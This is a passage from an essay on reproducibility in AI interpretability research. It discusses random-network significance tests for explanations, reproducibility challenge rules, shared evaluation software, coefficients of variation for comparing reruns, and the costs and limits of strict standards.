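*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar problem in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

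Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a suitable alternative. A researcher computes a score *T* for how well the explanation fits the trained network, then applies the whole method to *B* random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the result is significant at the 5% level only if none of them reaches the trained network's score, which gives p = 1/21 = 0.048. With 100, the result is still significant if up to four reach it.

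The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Researchers who made only the usual comparison with guessing would have credited the trained network with information that random processing of the words also preserves.

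Some results do pass the test. In another experiment, probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. Probes on the trained model's final layers clearly beat this stricter comparison, which suggests that those layers add geographical information. Because the choice of random network determines what the test can show, a report should state which kind it used.

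A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that an explanation is false, either. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat random networks. The other layers may still contain that information, because the individual words already contain much of it. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps for images of a single object.

This kind of test would have helped most with the concept bottlenecks. If the original papers had compared their named concepts with random directions, readers would have seen early on that high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The test would have helped much less with the failed LICO reruns, because the problem there was a missing training procedure.

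The p-value also describes only one trained network. Comparing that network with 20 random ones doesn't show whether another training run would give the same explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separately asks researchers to report how much their explanations vary across seeds, datasets and analysis choices.

More data will not always settle which explanation is right. In the paper's smallest example, two units copy the same input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. If the original team reports one unit and the second team finds the other, neither has made an error, and both should report that either unit is enough. To show that the full model uses both, a team has to switch on each unit separately by hand while the input is off and check that the output turns on.

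### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, invites researchers to rerun published work. The rules of its first edition, McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, required participants to report which parts of a paper they could reproduce and how much computing, time and communication this took, rather than "a simple Pass / Fail outcome". They also had to submit a plan when they registered, and the organizers expected them to discuss their work with the original authors.

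In 2026, the Challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* calls failures to reproduce "as valuable as confirmations" and says that reproducibility "is not a binary outcome". This supports using more than two verdicts, but the current rules provide no way to choose among them. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets no rule for deciding whether a rerun agrees with the original and no minimum for sample size or power. It doesn't ask for a plan in advance, and it "strongly" recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

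The 2018 rules would therefore have helped the disputed attribution reruns more than the 2026 rules. A registered plan could have included the rule for judging agreement that was missing in the CIFAR-10 dispute. If teams had been expected to contact authors, more of them would have asked about wrong or missing settings, although Fletcher and colleagues found that authors don't always reply.

Publication rules also affect which reruns people attempt. The Challenge only considers papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has accepted. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers could, for example, reject a class report that reruns a paper's experiments without finding anything of general interest. To earn the journal's reproducibility certification, a paper must go beyond "simple verification" by adding, for instance, new analyses or baselines.

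The journal favors extensions because readers often learn more from them than from a rerun that matches the original number. But a team with a limited budget may then spend it on a second dataset instead of the extra training runs needed to make its first result conclusive. The Challenge could reduce this pressure by judging plans before the results are known and accepting direct reruns whose design could settle an important claim.

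The 2026 call also covers only papers published since 2025, which excludes the original papers on LICO, contrastive explanations, label-free explanations and both types of concept bottleneck.

### Shared software and a coefficient for closeness

Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, as a common implementation of measures of faithfulness and stability. If both teams use it, differences in how they would have programmed the measures can't affect their scores, but differences in settings still can. For example, two teams that call the same insertion function with different canvases will repeat the problem in the invented case above.

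Teams that use the same software can also repeat the same mistake. The faulty accuracy report in Captum 0.9.0 would have misled every team that relied on it, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. A better procedure is to run both Quantus and independently written code on the same few maps before the experiment starts. If the scores differ, the team can find the cause without training a network.

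To measure how close two results are, Belz and colleagues used a coefficient of variation in their repeats of language evaluations. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives a version for small samples:

$$CV^* = \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here *n* is the number of results, *m* is their mean and *s** is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to underestimate it. Researchers usually multiply the answer by 100. In the paper's example, eight measurements of one language-processing system had a coefficient of 3.8.

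With one original and one rerun, the formula gives almost exactly the difference between the two results divided by their mean. For the acronym circuit's correlations of 0.66 and 0.72, this is 8.7%. That counts as good on the scale used by Belz and colleagues, but the result failed under MechEvalAgent's 5% limit.

But the coefficient can fail to show that a rerun contradicts the original paper's claim, for example when the paper reports that method A beats method B and the rerun finds the reverse.

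| | Original | Rerun | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score of A | 72 | 69 | 4.2 |
| Insertion score of B | 68 | 71 | 4.3 |
| Lead of A over B | 4 | −2 | 598 |

The rerun contradicts the claim, yet it looks excellent if the coefficient of variation is calculated from the separate scores. It looks extremely bad if the coefficient is calculated from the lead, because the formula divides by the average lead, which is close to zero. The coefficient also ignores the uncertainty that each team reports. With only two results, the standard deviation in the formula has a standard error of about 71% of its own size, compared with 27% for eight results.

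The coefficient is therefore useful for describing how much a score varies, but not for deciding whether a claim holds. *RecourseBench* (2026) tests methods for algorithmic recourse, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision from a model, such as approval for a loan. It sensibly uses the coefficient for individual scores and checks each method's claims separately.

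### Cost

The most obvious objection to these standards is that few teams have the resources to train dozens of large networks, and strict requirements might discourage people from attempting reruns.

Much of the procedure takes little time or computing power, however. Writing down a target quantity and a rule takes an afternoon, and saving raw scores takes disk space. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some comparisons with altered networks need no more than one pass of the data through the model, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling saved activations. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. A researcher who describes a finding as exploratory can skip most of the requirements, as long as nobody later cites it as confirmed.

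AI agents may reduce the cost of labour. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran an event where participants used coding agents to test ICML conference papers claim by claim. An automated judge checked the resulting logs, which included the simplifications the agents had made. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the first 750 eligible participants could receive $20 each in computing credit, or $15,000 in total. That budget is probably enough to rerun many evaluations on released weights, but not to retrain a large network several times.

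Retraining is expensive under any reporting standard. A team that can't afford it can test a narrower claim about the released network, or publish an inconclusive result that others can combine with their own. Original authors can help by releasing the weights from all their training runs, so later teams don't have to pay to repeat them.

### Tolerances that are too strict

A strict rule can also count harmless differences against a rerun, as with the acronym circuit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checklists are "brittle when evidence is mixed" and that graded judgements would better reflect uncertainty.

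A tolerance based on the uncertainty of both results avoids most of this problem, because it widens when the data are noisy. A very small fixed tolerance makes sense only for re-execution with the same weights, data and seeds, where the numbers should match except for rounding and small hardware effects. Even then, a mismatch is a reason to look for the cause before giving a verdict.

A team that tests 20 correct claims should expect about one result to fall outside its 95% prediction interval by chance. If one result falls just outside its interval and many others agree with the originals, the team should rerun that experiment again before calling the result a refutation.

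### Reproducible but wrong

More fundamentally, an explanation can be perfectly reproducible and still be wrong. For example, Rahman and colleagues' TCAV code reproduced its own scores exactly, including those for classifiers whose target concept it had missed. An edge detector would also produce the same map every time, even though it doesn't use the network.

The objection is correct, so the verdict "agrees" means only that the second team obtained a compatible result for the same target quantity. Researchers can separately test whether that quantity reveals what the model relies on, using planted shortcuts and random networks. Bai and colleagues similarly say that MechEvalAgent can find specific weaknesses but can't guarantee that a project that passes is good.

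Checking reproducibility first is still worthwhile because, if a concept score changes direction between training runs, no single score can describe what that type of model has learned. A team can also plant the same shortcut, such as a red dot, in the training images of five networks, then check whether the attribution method finds the dot and whether it does so in every network.
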